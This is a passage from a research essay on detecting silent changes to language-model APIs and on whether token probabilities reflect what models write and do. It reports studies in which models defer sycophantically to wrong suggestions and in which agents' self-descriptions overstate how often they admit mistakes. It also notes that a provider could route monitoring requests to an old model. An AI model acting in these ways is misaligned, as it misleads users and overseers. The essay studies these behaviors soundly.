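To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered copies of a model, with changes ranging from drastic to tiny, by fine-tuning the model, removing some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The smallest fine-tuning change is a single step on one example, taken from ordinary conversations with GPT-4 so that the training wouldn't teach the model anything conspicuous. They applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which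 gave 290 copies.

They compared their method with two others that need only text. One asks 100 multiple-choice questions about abstract algebra and compares the accuracy on each question. The other comes from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which first treated this problem as a two-sample test. This method collects replies to 25 prompts and counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If replies from different periods match less often than replies from the same period, the model has probably changed. Counting matching tokens makes better use of a small sample than checking whether whole replies are identical, because long replies are rarely identical.

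Accuracy here is the probability that an altered copy gets a higher score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are based on one request per prompt every hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
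| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two methods differ much more clearly in cost than in accuracy, where their confidence intervals overlap. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions were reliable only when one in sixteen was removed, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less computation and changes the model through a small set of added numbers. After one step, LoRA had moved the weights of one small model about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had.

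*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also found that Model Equality Testing is poor at detecting small changes. When a provider secretly replaced a smaller model with a compressed version of it, the test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to its false alarm rate of 0.05. The test could also flag an unchanged model because a provider ran it on different software.

### Suspected changes in commercial services

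Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each one model from one provider) hourly for more than four months. Testing every hour at the 5% level would produce over 400 false alarms per endpoint per year, so they set a much stricter rule. They compared the latest 24 readings with the 24 before them, and reported a change only if the average difference was above 1 nat and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Comparing whole days also keeps the daily rise and fall in traffic from looking like a change. But the rule would miss many of the small changes that the method detected in TinyChange.

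They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints run by seven of the ten providers, a little under one per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users might expect a provider's copy of such a model to stay the same, since the published weights do. They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 cases are good evidence that the log-probabilities shifted, but the reasons are unknown.

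### Which services return log-probabilities

The method's main weakness is that most services don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. Of the 710 that replied, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities.

The leading companies now offer little access to log-probabilities. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Anthropic has never provided them and OpenAI provides none for its GPT-5 models. The claim about OpenAI is slightly too strong, because a user on its developer forum reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* getting them from these models by setting the reasoning effort to "none", though not when also requiring the reply to follow a fixed data format. OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists that setting as available for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1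 Sol, so this workaround can't be used with the last two. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash return no log-probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

To detect changes in services that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts on which two or more tokens tie for first place. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, almost any change to the model becomes as easy to detect as possible when two tokens tie, whereas a small change becomes impossible to detect when one token leads.

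Temperature divides the logits, so it also divides the difference between them. Suppose an update shifts the log-odds between tokens A and B by 0.01 nats. In the first case below, the tokens start out tied and the update favors A. In the second, A leads by 0.50 nats and the update reduces its lead to 0.49.

| Temperature | Probability of A, starting from a tie | Probability of A, starting from a lead |
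|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 → 0.502 | 0.622 → 0.620 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 → 0.525 | 0.993 → 0.993 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 → 0.731 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| 0.001 | 0.500 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 |

At a temperature of 1, a tester would need hundreds of thousands of samples to notice either change. At 0.001, the tester would need only a handful to notice the change that started from a tie, but couldn't realistically collect enough to notice the other.

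With two tokens, the theorem reduces to one expression. The information that each sample provides about a small shift in log-odds is proportional to

p(1 − p) / T²

where p is A's probability at temperature T. In a tie, p(1 − p) stays at 0.25 while T² shrinks, so the information grows without limit. If A leads, 1 − p shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, which is much faster than T² shrinks, and the information falls to zero. (The theorem has one exception, a change that moves the tied tokens' logits by exactly the same amount. This leaves the tie in place, but almost no change to the weights does it.)

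This also follows from the half-margin rule. Greedy decoding misses small changes on most prompts, but a tie has a margin of zero, so even the smallest shift between the two tokens can decide the greedy answer.

### Finding and using the ties

Rounding makes exact ties between tokens common. When two tokens tie, noise from batching changes which one is chosen from request to request, so a tester who sends the same prompt repeatedly at temperature zero gets two different answers.

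Chauvin and colleagues use this to find ties without seeing any probabilities:

1. Send many one-token prompts to the model, three times each, at temperature zero.
2. Keep the prompts that produce more than one first token. An even tie will do so in three tries 75% of the time.
3. Send five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each token normally appears.
4. To check for a change later, send each of the five prompts three more times and compare the frequencies using total variation, averaged over the prompts.

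If the model has changed, most of the ties will have broken, and each prompt will produce the same token every time. A single prompt would be weak evidence, because an unbroken tie also gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. But five independent, unbroken ties would all do so only about one time in a thousand.

On a version of TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an accuracy of 0.90 with hourly checks for $2.20 per year. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero reached 0.61 at the same price and 0.88 at $67 per year. The tied prompts were almost as accurate as log-probability tracking, with an accuracy of 0.87 even on models that differed by one fine-tuning step.

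Ties were also easy to find on commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues tested 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one tie on 73% of endpoints with 1,000 prompts each, and on 76% with 2,000. Including models that had to reason before answering raised the share to 78%. A prompt that produced a tie on one provider's copy of a model was more likely than other prompts to produce one on another provider's copy. But ties on one model barely helped predict ties on a different model, so a tester has to search for them on each model separately.

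They monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One has a public explanation. According to the provider Together AI's changelog, on January 29, 2026, it began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct, a different model with twice as many parameters. This confirms that the method works on a live service, but a complete replacement is much easier to detect than the small alterations in TinyChange.

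The method also needs control of the temperature, which some newer models, such as GPT-5-nano and Claude Sonnet 5, don't allow.

### What a detected change leaves open

These tests can show that a model's outputs have changed, but not which preference changed or whether the change matters. One step of fine-tuning on an ordinary conversation is enough to trigger them, even though it is unlikely to noticeably change what the model recommends. New chips or software can trigger them too. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, the tokens in the list changed but their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers suspect a superficial change in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

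The size of the test result is also a poor guide to how much a change matters. Log-probability tracking gives every token in the list equal weight, unlike KL divergence, which weights tokens by their probability. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 0.98 and nineteen others share the remaining 0.02. If the log-probability of each of the nineteen falls by 1 nat, only 1.3% of the probability moves, but the average difference is 0.95 nats, nearly the threshold for a suspected change.

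A test that finds nothing doesn't rule out a change either. A provider could make replies shorter without affecting the first token, or recognize the monitoring requests and send them to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues see their tests as a cheap way to decide when to investigate more closely.

### Testing named options

The next step is to test the options the tester cares about. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a similar test on companies that resell access to other companies' models. They send each of five prompts 50 times, asking the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colors. They then compare how often it picks each option with how often the genuine model did in 1,000 stored answers per prompt.

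For each prompt, a chi-squared test measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the two models were identical. Miao and colleagues combine the five p-values into one with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest. If one prompt has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have values of 0.4 to 0.7, the combined p-value is about 0.005. With 250 requests, costing $0.003 to $0.048, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for each of four models they examined in detail. The test works without log-probabilities or a low temperature. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar test to the tools that an agent chooses.

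These options are only used to identify a model, so a significant result is as ambiguous as before. Miao and colleagues found that changed settings could also make a model fail the test, and they note that the test alone can't distinguish a substituted model from other changes to the service. Someone studying a preference would instead choose options that represent it, such as "ask the user first" and "delete the file", and measure their log-odds before and after the update.

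Measuring the log-odds a thousand times for one prompt can show very precisely that they changed for that prompt, but the change might come from one word in it. It is better to write several wordings in advance, put each option first in half of them, and calculate one shift in log-odds per wording. If the update had no consistent effect, each shift would be as likely to be positive as negative. Six independent shifts would then all have the same sign with probability 2/2⁶, or 3%, so six is the smallest number of wordings that can reach the 5% level this way. In Huang and Liu's experiment on choosing a number, the log-odds fell for all eighteen wordings. The chance of such agreement would be about one in 131,000 if the wordings were independent, but similar wordings aren't fully independent, so the true chance is higher.

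Testing many preferences makes false alarms more likely. A tester who checks twenty unchanged preferences, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.25%. If the tester can only sample answers, detecting a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 then takes about 260 answers per version instead of about 140. The combined p-value that Miao and colleagues use also accounts for multiple tests, but it only shows whether anything in the set changed. To find out which preference changed, the tester needs a corrected result for each.

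Averaging many log-probability readings removes most of the noise, so even trivial shifts can be statistically significant. For example, a shift of 0.05 nats in the log-odds moves an evenly split model only from 50% to 51.2%. The tester should decide beforehand how large a shift would matter, and report its size along with the p-value. It also helps to repeat the measurements on a copy of the model trained for just as long on unrelated text, since almost any training will move the log-odds somewhat.

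## Whether the probabilities match what the model writes and does

Imagine that a tester offers a model two options, A for "ask the user first" and B for "delete the file". Further training raises the probability of "B" as the first token of the reply from 5% to 30%. In the narrow sense used here, this is already a shift in preference. But the tester probably wants to conclude that the model has become more willing to delete files. That conclusion depends on four premises:

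1. The token stands for the written answer, so a model that gives "B" a higher probability also chooses B more often in its full replies.
2. The shift survives when the model reasons in writing before it answers.
3. A model that chooses B more often when asked will delete files more often when it works as an agent.
4. The shift matters even though A is still the most probable answer.

### The first token and the written answer

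Chatbots often begin a reply with something other than an option's letter. Take a model that is choosing between A and C. Its first token is "Sure" with probability 0.90, "C" with 0.06 and "A" with 0.04. After "Sure", it goes on to choose A 80% of the time and C 20%. Over complete replies, the probabilities are:

P(A) = 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.76

P(C) = 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.24

C is more likely than A at the first token (log-odds of 0.41 nats) but less likely over complete replies (−1.15 nats). If training swapped the first-token probabilities of "A" and "C", a tester who looked only at the first token would report that the preference had reversed, even though the probability that the reply chooses A would rise only from 0.76 to 0.78.

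Wang, Ma and colleagues documented this kind of mismatch in *My Answer is C* (2024), using six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, which are now several generations old. They tested the models on MMLU and on 414 survey questions about public issues, asking each question ten times with the options in a different order each time. For each question, they recorded which option letter had the highest probability as the first token. They also had the model write a greedy reply and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in that reply.

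On the survey questions, the letter didn't match the reply 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Stricter instructions, up to telling the model to start with a single letter, reduced the mismatch in five of the six models but didn't eliminate it.

Refusals caused part of the mismatch, but a considerable share of it did not involve them. The smallest Llama 2 model declined to answer up to 51.4% of the survey questions, so its first-token letters could suggest an opinion where its reply gave none. It also refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios.

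Much the same team then compared the accuracy of the two methods on MMLU. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, report these results:

| Model | Letter and reply disagree | Accuracy of the letter | Accuracy of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

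The letters make Gemma look only slightly better than guessing, which would score 25%, while its replies were right about half the time. (The mismatch rates for the other three models also appear in *My Answer is C*, so only Gemma's is new evidence.)

One cause is that Gemma usually began its reply with "Answer:" and the Llama 2 models began with a space, so the answer letter came later. Reading Gemma's third token and Llama's second gave slightly more stable answers, but the written replies were still more stable. Both papers advise evaluators to read the text the model writes.

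The mismatch rates don't show how well first-token probabilities track changes in answers. A first-token reading that picks the wrong option could still move in the right direction when training changes a preference. In the "Sure" example, the reading moves in the right direction but exaggerates the change. The log-odds move by 0.81 nats at the first token but by only 0.11 nats over complete replies. To measure how far the preference has moved, a tester would need to compare the probabilities with written replies both before and after training.

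*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark, reports better agreement. It asked models to pick the moral of each of 709 fables from five options. In open models, it reports, the probabilities of the option letters gave results equivalent to the generated answers. However, it counted the first token the model generated as the answer. Under greedy decoding, if that token is a letter, it must be the most probable letter. The agreement therefore suggests that these models nearly always began with a letter when asked to, but it doesn't show that a longer reply would have made the same choice.

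A match between a letter's probability and the letter the model writes is also weak evidence that the model would give the same answer to a reworded question. When Marcuzzo and colleagues presented each moral separately as a true-or-false question, even the best models contradicted their earlier choices in about 20% of cases.

### When one opening word has nearly all the probability

Training can make the first token so predictable that it contains almost no information about the answer. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured how models begin their answers to school mathematics problems, ignoring any spaces or formatting markers. Typical openers are "First", "Let" and "To". The chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opener an average probability of 99.5%.

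All other tokens, including any option letters, then share the remaining 0.5%. If "A" has a probability of 0.0002 and "B" has 0.0001, their log-odds are 0.69 nats, a preference of two to one. But only three replies in 10,000 would start with either letter. Kim and No used mathematics problems, so a question with lettered options might produce a very different first token. Their result is a reason to check first-token readings, but it doesn't show that they always fail.

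They also tested whether the favorite opener was better than the alternatives by forcing each model to begin with a different word:

| Model | Probability of the top opener | Accuracy with the top opener | Accuracy with the 20th most probable opener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, before chat training | lower and less concentrated | 70.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, chat version | 99.5% | 96.7% | 96.6% |
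| Qwen3.6 27B | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.3% | 87.7% | 85.4% |

The chat version of Gemma was about three million times more likely to begin with its top-ranked opener than with its 20th, but its answers were correct equally often with either. A token's high probability is therefore poor evidence that the model does better with it.

Training helps to explain this. In the reinforcement learning that Kim and No study, a model writes several solutions, and training makes every token in the successful ones more probable, including the opener. The most common opener appears in more successful solutions than any other, so its probability keeps rising even if it didn't help produce them. An opener can therefore become more probable without the model shifting towards a different answer.

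The first token can still affect a solution's style and method. Kim and No found that solutions with different first tokens differed in meaning even after they removed those tokens.

### Option order and prompt format

First-token letters also depend on details of the prompt unrelated to the options. In one test, *My Answer is C* included a dummy question with the line "Answer: C" to illustrate the format. The largest Llama 2 model then gave C the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt told it to start with a single letter. Since the options were shuffled, no consistent set of opinions could produce so many Cs. The model's written replies were spread more evenly across the options.

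*Look at the Text* measured how much each model's answers varied when the researchers introduced typing errors or reordered the options. The scores below are entropies in bits, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0 and one that splits evenly between two answers scores 1.

| Model | Typos, letter | Typos, reply | Reordered options, letter | Reordered options, reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
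| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The written replies were more stable for every model except Mistral, whose letters and replies usually agreed. Reordering the options caused the most variation in both letters and replies.

A model that refuses to answer regardless of the order would score a perfect 0, so a low score doesn't always show that a model's answers are stable. In the survey results in *My Answer is C*, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 1.19 for letters and 0.41 for replies, but it also refused very often, which may explain the lower score for replies. Refusals are a less likely explanation for the MMLU results.

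Correcting the probabilities for letter bias helps only partly, because it can't recover an answer from a position where the model isn't yet answering. A method called PriDe estimates how much a model favors each letter regardless of the answer it labels, then removes that bias from the probabilities. For the two models whose most probable letter disagreed with their written reply more than half the time, the written replies still showed less letter bias than the corrected probabilities did.

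The order of the options can affect a model's probabilities even when the options aren't labeled with letters. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts that imply what the probabilities should be. In one, someone draws a marble at random from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones, so red should have a probability of just over 50%. GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. GPT-4o-mini often favored whichever option came first, and Llama 3.1 8B favored the second, regardless of the numbers. The probabilities also depended on which words were used as the options.

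Subtracting the log-odds before training from the log-odds after it removes such a bias only if training leaves the bias unchanged. If training makes a model more likely to pick the first option, every option listed first will appear to have become more preferred.

### The answer after written reasoning

Many current models reason at length before they answer. The reasoning usually states a conclusion, such as "so B is the better choice", and the answer token mostly repeats it. The token's probability is then close to 1 whichever option the reasoning favored, for the same reason that judges' scores narrow after they write an explanation. This probability reflects how clearly the reasoning settled on an option, but it doesn't measure how likely the model was to settle on that option when it started reasoning.

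The probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

P(A) = P(r₁) × P(A | r₁) + P(r₂) × P(A | r₂) + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the possible reasoning texts, often called traces.

Suppose 60% of a model's traces conclude in favor of A and 40% in favor of B, and the final token follows the conclusion with probability 0.99. The log-odds of A after any single trace are then either 4.60 or −4.60 nats, although the model's overall probability of answering A is 0.598, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.40 nats. If training lowers the share of traces that favor A to 45%, single traces will still give 4.60 or −4.60, and only the frequency of each value will change.

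A tester therefore has to sample complete traces and count the answers. Reading the final token's log-probability saves almost no samples here, because each trace makes the final token nearly certain and almost all the variation is between traces. Detecting the fall from 60% to 45% with 80% power at the 5% level would take about 170 traces from each version of the model.

A single greedy output doesn't show how many alternatives the model had. *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon* (Yang and Holtzman, 2025) measures how many options a model effectively has at each step. Its "branching factor" is the exponential of the average entropy per token, in nats, so a model that always chose evenly between two tokens would have a factor of 2. The factor was about 12 for Llama models before chat training and 1.2 afterwards, and it usually fell as the text got longer. Answers that follow long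 reasoning therefore usually come when the model has the fewest options.

But small uncertainties multiply over many tokens. A branching factor of 1.2 over 200 tokens is equivalent to a choice among 1.2²⁰⁰ (about 7 × 10¹⁵) equally likely texts. A model can put nearly all its probability on one token at most steps and still spread its probability across different conclusions.

Yang and Holtzman also made models choose an alternative to their most probable token partway through an answer, and accuracy dropped sharply. But in Kim and No's experiments, a rare first word did little harm in the chat models. The tasks and models differ, but together the results suggest that the influential choices often come after the opening.

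### Deference before and during reasoning

Reasoning can change a model's answers enough that measurements made without it don't match how the model behaves when it reasons. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy in six models, using about 3,000 questions with correct answers and about 3,000 without. The prompt contained no suggestion, a suggestion from the user, or one attributed to a Stanford professor. In each case, the model either answered directly or reasoned first, always with greedy decoding.

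The suggested option was never the one the model had picked without a suggestion, and on questions with a correct answer it was always wrong. These are the shares of questions on which models gave up a correct answer for the professor's wrong one:

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.7% | 18.4% |
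| Gemma 2 9B | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that reasoning generally reduces sycophancy, but it had the opposite effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude also deferred more after reasoning when the suggestion came from the user, and when its original answer had been wrong. A test without reasoning would therefore overstate deference in some models and understate it in others.

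They then used the logits of the three open models to look for the point at which the answer changes. They took the logit of the model's independent answer, which it gives without a suggestion, and subtracted the logit of the answer it gives with one. A positive result means the model leans towards its independent answer. They calculated this difference at the first output token, before any reasoning, and at ten points along the reasoning.

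The models leaned towards the suggested answer before writing any reasoning. Even at that point, the lean was weaker when the prompt asked for reasoning. So token probabilities at the start of the reply contain some information about deference, but they also depend on the form of answer the prompt requests.

When a model's answers were sycophantic both with and without reasoning, its lean towards the suggestion grew as it reasoned. When only the direct answer was sycophantic, the model leaned towards the suggestion at first, then shifted away from it during the reasoning. When only the reasoned answer was sycophantic, the model shifted towards the suggestion.

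Some of this pattern arises because Feng and colleagues grouped the examples by direct answer and reasoned answer, which largely determines where each group starts and ends. The gradual change in between is more informative, but an average can change gradually even if each model's probabilities shift suddenly, at a different point in each example.

The written reasoning was an unreliable guide to these changes. When reasoning led a model away from the suggestion, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion. When a model deferred on a question with a correct answer, the most common pattern was for its reasoning to support another answer, or none, and then switch abruptly to the suggested one. A tester therefore has to count the final answers, not the conclusions the reasoning seems to support.

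### Restarting the reasoning from the middle

Researchers can also see when an answer becomes likely by stopping the reasoning at some point and letting the model finish it many times. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) did this with four reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each conversation, the user talks about something personal, then asks a school science question and suggests a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that the model usually got right without this pressure.

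The method works as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning, and the researcher splits it into sentences.
2. At the end of each sentence, the model completes the reasoning 20 times by sampling.
3. The researcher records the share of completions that reach the correct answer.
4. A sentence's importance is that share just before the sentence minus the share just after it.

If the share of correct answers drops from 80% to 20% after a sentence, that sentence's importance is 0.60. Duszenko calls a sentence with an importance of at least 0.50 a "sycophantic anchor".

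He also tracked the log-odds of the correct answer against the user's suggestion by adding "the answer is:" after each sentence of the model's reasoning and measuring the probability of each option. In one conversation, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the user suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about the boundaries of tectonic plates. When the model mentioned the tsunami, the log-odds of the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, fell from 5.4 nats (about 220 to 1 in its favor) to −2.4 nats.

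In one model, 87% of the traces that ended in deference contained a strong anchor, compared with 13% of those that ended correctly. Duszenko infers that deference depends on single decisive sentences, whereas correct reasoning builds up over many. But part of the difference may arise because the share of correct answers has little room to rise. If a model would answer correctly 80% of the time from the start, no sentence can raise that share by 50 points unless the share has first fallen.

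The number of anchors also fits poorly with the idea that one sentence decides the answer. Importances within a trace add up to the share of correct answers at the start minus the share at the end, which can't exceed 1. Duszenko counts 1,462 sycophantic anchors in that model, and at most about 140 of its 509 traces contain any. Those traces would average at least ten anchors each, so the share of correct answers must have fallen and recovered many times within them.

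To test whether the prompt alone settles the outcome, Duszenko trained simple classifiers to detect sycophancy from the models' internal activity:

| Model | Accuracy at the end of the prompt | Accuracy at the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 72.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.2% | 74.1% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 66.7% | 78.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. Duszenko concludes that deference emerges during the reasoning and that the prompt doesn't determine it. The model's state before reasoning is a weak predictor of deference, but in every model except Llama, more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing was already present at the end of the prompt. It seems that the prompt affects how likely deference is and the reasoning determines whether it happens.

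### From answers to actions

A model that writes that it would ask before deleting a file may not ask when it is working on a task. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared how models describe their behavior with what they do as agents in *AgentHabit*. They defined 23 aspects of behavior, each with three to five possible labels, such as when an agent asks the user questions and how it responds to criticism. The agents worked on 86 everyday tasks, three times each, and could search the web, run code and question a simulated user. A judge model then labeled every run.

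Fourteen of the models also completed a multiple-choice questionnaire about their own typical behavior. They answered each question ten times, with the options in varying orders. The most common answer matched the most common behavior 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random answers.

A model's answers matched the behavior of the other thirteen models 48.7% of the time, almost as often as they matched its own behavior. For most models, the questionnaire therefore seems to reflect how assistants behave in general more than how that particular model behaves. Claude Opus 5 was the clearest exception. Its answers matched its own behavior 56.5% of the time and that of other models 31.8% of the time.

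Some of the gaps between the models' answers and their behavior were large. In 96.4% of their answers, models chose the option of openly admitting mistakes when a user finds a problem, but they openly admitted mistakes in only 22.9% of the relevant runs. They always chose the option of acknowledging uncertainty or limitations in their conclusions, but acknowledged them in 31.3% of runs. The models also gave some unflattering answers, usually reporting that they don't visibly check their first result.

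Song and colleagues also tested whether probabilities reveal more than the questionnaire does. They gave four open models each question without any options, then took the full description of each possible behavior as the reply and calculated its average log-probability per token.

| Comparison for the four open models | Same most common or most probable behavior |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire and actions | 45.7% |
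| Probabilities and actions | 28.3% |
| Probabilities and questionnaire | 33.7% |

Picking a description at random would match the agents' actions about 25% of the time, given the number of options. The 28.3% is 26 matches out of 92, which isn't clearly better than chance.

This is a poor result for that way of measuring probabilities, but it doesn't show that log-odds between options fail to predict actions. The descriptions were long sentences that a model would be unlikely to write as a reply, so their probabilities depended heavily on wording. When Song and colleagues added up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, the top choice stayed the same for only 30.4% of the questions.

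On one of the 23 aspects, whether and when an agent asks the user questions, the probabilities matched the actions of all four models. The questionnaire answers didn't match the probabilities for any model. With so many aspects compared, and three of the four models being closely related Gemma models, a few such results could be luck.

Training on another model's behavior also changed little. Song and colleagues trained Gemma 4 12B on runs by Claude Opus 5, once to imitate them and once to prefer them to its own. On a scale where 1 means identical behavior, Gemma's similarity to Opus went from 0.604 to 0.601 with imitation and to 0.607 with preference training. Both methods aim to make Opus's tokens more probable, which might make Gemma behave more like Opus, but the training was light, with 27 and 75 updates respectively, and may not have moved the probabilities far.

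Measuring token probabilities at the moment the agent acts would be more direct. If the next token names the tool, as in Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service example, its probability is the probability of that action, given everything the agent has read and written so far. If the agent reasons first, or can reach the decision by different routes, the measurement still requires several complete runs. The questionnaire takes less compute, but on these figures it would often give the wrong answer.

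### When a shift without a flip matters

A shift in a token's probability may seem unimportant while the top answer stays the same, even if the probability reflects what the model writes and does. If a model always decodes greedily, always receives the same prompt and always answers A, a shift in A's probability from 95% to 70% makes no practical difference.

This objection is correct, but it applies to few real uses because many services sample their answers. A fall in A's probability from 95% to 70% raises B's share of the answers from 5% to 30% at a temperature of 1, and from 0.7% to 20% at a temperature of 0.6.

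Yang and Holtzman's results offer the objection some support, because sampling settings often affect chat models less than other models. They tested accuracy on science and mathematics questions at settings up to a temperature of 1 with no tokens removed. Compared with a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9, that setting lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 70B from 78.0% to 63.5%, but that of its chat version only from 78.5% to 75.9%. However, the accuracy of a smaller chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 63.0% to 50.5%, so the effect isn't small for all chat models. These questions also have correct answers, on which a good model should be confident. Sampling may change answers to questions of preference more.

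Small differences matter more when a model is used many times. Lovering and colleagues give the example of a model that always recommends one restaurant in a city with hundreds of equally good ones. No single user would notice anything wrong, but the other restaurants would lose customers. If a model that samples its answers goes from recommending a restaurant 40% of the time to 60%, that restaurant gains 200,000 recommendations in every million. If no other restaurant started above 40%, it was the top answer both before and after the change.

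Users also word the same question in different ways. Suppose the lead of A over B follows a bell curve across these wordings, with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats. If the average lead is 2.94 nats (95% against 5%), greedy decoding gives B for about 2.5% of the wordings. If the average lead falls to 0.85 nats (70% against 30%), it gives B for about 29%. Users would notice this change, but a greedy test with only one wording would probably miss it.

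An answer with a narrower margin is also easier to change later. If a user's remark, further training or compression shifted the log-odds by 1 nat toward B, it would flip an answer that led by 0.85 nats but not one that led by 2.94. In Arvin's example, a student's remark moved the log-odds by about 5.7 nats.

The objection still holds for a system that uses fixed prompts, greedy decoding and repeatable arithmetic, or for one that reuses stored answers. It is also reasonable when the margin stays too wide for any likely influence to overcome and the less probable answer isn't one that would be serious even if rare. In these cases, a tester can report that training moved the probabilities but shouldn't predict a visible change in behavior.

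### Checks on a measured shift

The first thing to check is the total probability of the listed options. Lovering and colleagues count variants such as "red" and "Red" together, and suggest that comparing the options becomes meaningful when this total is high, for example above 0.75. In their marble prompts, the total for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.38 before chat training and 0.80 after. Comparing those two versions by log-odds alone would mean comparing less than half of one distribution with most of the other. The total should therefore be high both before and after training, and a large change in it needs an explanation, such as more refusals or a new opening phrase.

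If the options' total probability is low, the tester can start the reply with words such as "The answer is" and measure the options there, as Duszenko did. This makes the options probable, but it measures what the model would choose if it had to answer at that point. A model that would normally refuse or reason first might have chosen differently.

Reordering the options helps separate a preference for an option from a bias toward a letter or position. Four options have 24 possible orders, but moving the last option to the front three times gives four orders that together put each option in each position once. The tester should use the same orders before and after training and average the log-odds across them. If an option's log-odds rise only when it comes first, the model's position bias has probably changed.

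Paraphrases do the same for the wording of the question. Some should change the question's form, such as by asking about each option separately, because that kind of change produced the 20% contradiction rate in *MORABLES*. A shift that appears with lettered options but disappears with true-or-false questions may be specific to the test format.

Finally, the tester should compare the probabilities with text sampled at a temperature of 1 with no tokens removed. If the measured probability of A is 0.70, about 70 of a hundred complete replies should choose A, and fewer than 61 or more than 79 would suggest a mismatch. For a whole set of questions, the tester can more efficiently draw one reply to each and compare the share that choose A with A's average probability. With 400 questions, the standard error of that share is at most 2.5 percentage points. The tester should make the comparison both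 before and after training, because the two measures can agree at first and then diverge once training changes how the model begins its replies. For a model that reasons or acts, each sample must be a complete trace or a complete run.
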